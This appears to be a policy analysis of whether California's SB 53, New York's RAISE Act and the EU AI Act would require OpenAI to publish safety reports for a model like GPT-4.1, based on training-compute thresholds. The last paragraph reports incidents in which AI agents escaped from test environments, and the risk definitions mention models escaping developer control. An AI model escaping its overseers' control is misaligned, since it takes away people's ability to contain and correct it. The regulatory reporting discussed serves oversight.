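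If OpenAI made GPT-4.1 by training GPT-4o further, the total computation was probably below 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o up to March 2025 each took between 1% and 100% of the computation used for the original. If the same range holds for GPT-4.1, its total would be between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 7.6 × 10²⁵. With Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o, the total could just reach 10²⁶. It could be higher if OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 from scratch on its newer hardware, which it may have done.

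| Threshold | Law | If GPT-4.1 took less | If GPT-4.1 took more | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose models | probably no duties | documents for regulators and customers, public summary of training content | above |
| 10²⁵ | EU, models with systemic risk | no extra duties unless the Commission decides otherwise | notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security | probably above |
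| 10²⁶ | California | no report | public report at launch, with severe-risk results | unknown |
| 10²⁶ | New York, from January 2027 | no report | similar public report | unknown |

The American threshold is high. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only the figures for xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10²⁶.

### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and has presumably trained at least one model above the threshold.

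Anyone who releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report on their website. The first part covers basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and their results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
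- what else it did for this model under its published safety framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough. If GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, such a report would have shown whether OpenAI ran any severe-risk tests on it, information that was missing from the launch post.

The report is due no later than the model's release. A release means making the model available for others to use, so OpenAI would have had to publish the report by the API launch, not a month later when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT.

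The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths or injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. GPT-4.1's main strength was coding, but a criminal who uses a model to write malware and directs the attack personally is probably outside this definition.

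The report doesn't have to cover hallucinations, biased answers, sycophancy or a chatbot that strays from its job. A report that met only the legal minimum would have been of little use to a bank deciding whether to replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. The developer can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

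If training GPT-4.1 took 10²⁶ operations or fewer, OpenAI would not have to publish a report. Lawmakers amended the bill to exclude general-purpose models below this threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the final text, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require another law.

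California also has an older rule without a frontier threshold. According to the official summary of Senate Bill 53, developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 must post documentation about the systems' training data when they make them publicly available. The deadline for existing systems was 1 January 2026. This rule appears to cover GPT-4.1, but it doesn't require developers to publish safety results.

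### When an update needs a new report

Further training counts towards California's threshold. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and later another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the improved version is a frontier model even though the original was not. If OpenAI built GPT-4.1 on GPT-4o, it would have to add together the computation used for both. The law doesn't mention distillation, so the computation used to train a larger model probably would not count towards the total for a model distilled from it.

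Once a model is above the threshold, the developer must issue a new report only for a "substantially modified" version. The law does not define this phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company can therefore set a high bar, but it must publish that bar and keep to it, because it can also be fined for breaking its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

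OpenAI's criteria would determine whether a Pro version of a frontier model needs its own report, since the Pro version uses its extra computation for answering, not training. They would also determine whether an update needs one, such as the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI documented 24 days after release. A delay like that would now break the law if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the update met OpenAI's criteria for a substantial modification.

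### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers far more models. Under guidelines from the European Commission, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or certain other kinds of content. GPT-4.1 produces text and was almost certainly far above that number. *Article 53* on the European Commission's website sets out four duties for the provider of such a model:

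- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

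Only the last of these requires publication. The technical documentation is closer to a system card, but the public has no right to see it, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

The second duty would have helped GPT-4.1's business customers most. A company that wanted to use the model for tax research or legal work could have expected information on the model's weaknesses, though the provider could have withheld trade secrets. Article 53 doesn't give the same right to someone who only uses the finished product, such as a programmer using Copilot.

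More duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Article 51* on the European Commission's website. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattacks, and test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon that companies with very capable models must also have outside experts test them, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

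These risks include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This list is broader than California's and covers some of the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from its own framework. But the duties that Arab48 lists all concern how a provider manages risk or what it tells the authorities, and none requires it to publish test results.

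If Epoch AI is right about GPT-4.1, an identical new model would be in the systemic-risk group. GPT-4.1 mini and nano might not be, because they were smaller. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o mini took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI gave to all ChatGPT users, could therefore have had the lighter duties.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, according to Arab48. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, but it does not replace them.

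OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to comply for GPT-4.1. The transition rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers this grace period for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1 before the deadline, it may never have to produce these documents for the model. An identical model released in late 2026 would have no grace period.

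OpenAI might argue that a later update belongs to an older model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a provider's later changes to its own model never create a new one. The provider still has to keep the documentation up to date, but an upgrade with a new name might look like a new model to a customer when it is legally the same one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies become providers only if they modify a model using more than a third of its original training computation. If GPT-4.1 took 10²⁵ operations, a customer would need more than 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The customers most likely to damage GPT-4.1 with bad training data would therefore have no duty under these rules to document the result.

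### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law into line with California's. The original version would have applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computation, but the final version uses California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. According to IRMI, the law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which would include one that OpenAI offered to customers there.

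New York's required transparency report starts with the same basic facts as California's, including the release date, languages and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. Since the two laws are so similar, New York will probably also require large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A model like GPT-4.1 should get the same result in both states.

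The main difference may be that New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can make rules as well as enforce the law. But the Act itself sets the 10²⁶ threshold, so extending the reporting requirement to smaller models would probably take another amendment.

### Would a page like the hub be enough?

California's law requires a developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website but does not otherwise prescribe a format. A page of scores could therefore serve as the report if it contained all the required information. The hub lacked some of that information when OpenAI opened it in May 2025.

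| Duty | Would the original hub satisfy it? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model (California, New York) | no | intended uses, restrictions and other required details |
| Severe-risk assessments and results (California, probably New York) | no | any severe-risk results, and the role of outside evaluators |
| Technical documentation for the authorities (EU) | in small part | the training process and the rest of the evaluation |
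| Information for companies that build on the model (EU) | in part | a fuller account of capabilities and limitations |
| Summary of training content (EU) | no | the summary itself |

The hub would also have been too late under California's law, because OpenAI posted GPT-4.1's scores 30 days after the API release. OpenAI could have fixed both problems by adding a few paragraphs and publishing them on launch day. Most of the hub's tests would then have been optional, since hallucinations and conflicts between instructions rarely bear on catastrophic risk as California defines it. The jailbreak scores are more relevant because they help show whether a model's safeguards work.

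In Europe, the hub's scores would have been most useful to companies that build on OpenAI's models. The hub tests whether a model obeys a developer over a user, and these companies need to know about that kind of limitation. The Act doesn't require OpenAI to publish this information, so OpenAI could send it to customers privately.

### Can a company still declare a model "not frontier"?

In April 2025, OpenAI could decide that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report by stating that it was not a frontier model. A month later, it explained that the model had no new modalities and was less intelligent than o3. Neither reason would matter in California today, where a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needs a report.

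In practice, though, the company itself calculates a model's training computation. It doesn't have to publish the figure or tell the state that a model fell below the threshold. If OpenAI released another model without a report, outsiders could not tell whether the law exempted the model or OpenAI had broken the law. An independent estimate would do little to settle the question, as Epoch AI's uncertainty about GPT-4.5 shows.

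An employee could expose a false claim. The California law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law and report it to the state's Attorney General. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

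Legislators evidently saw the problem, because they required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered. It can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to make any change.

Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was the newer flagship. Even with an accurate count, GPT-5 could therefore be below California's threshold while GPT-4.5, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model, is above it. If the law had been in force in August 2025, it might not have required the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.

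The EU gives companies less room to decide. *Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception because of its "specific characteristics". OpenAI could argue much as Heidecke did for GPT-4.1, but it would have to provide evidence, and the Commission could reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk without a notification, including a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are great enough. It must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, so the public should at least learn of the classification.

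The penalties are larger as well. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). On OpenAI's 2024 revenue, 3% would be about $110 million. The Commission can also request access to a model to test it, or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance.

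The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. With this second group, the Commission was enforcing the only publication duty that applies to every provider, but that duty doesn't cover safety results.

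In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.
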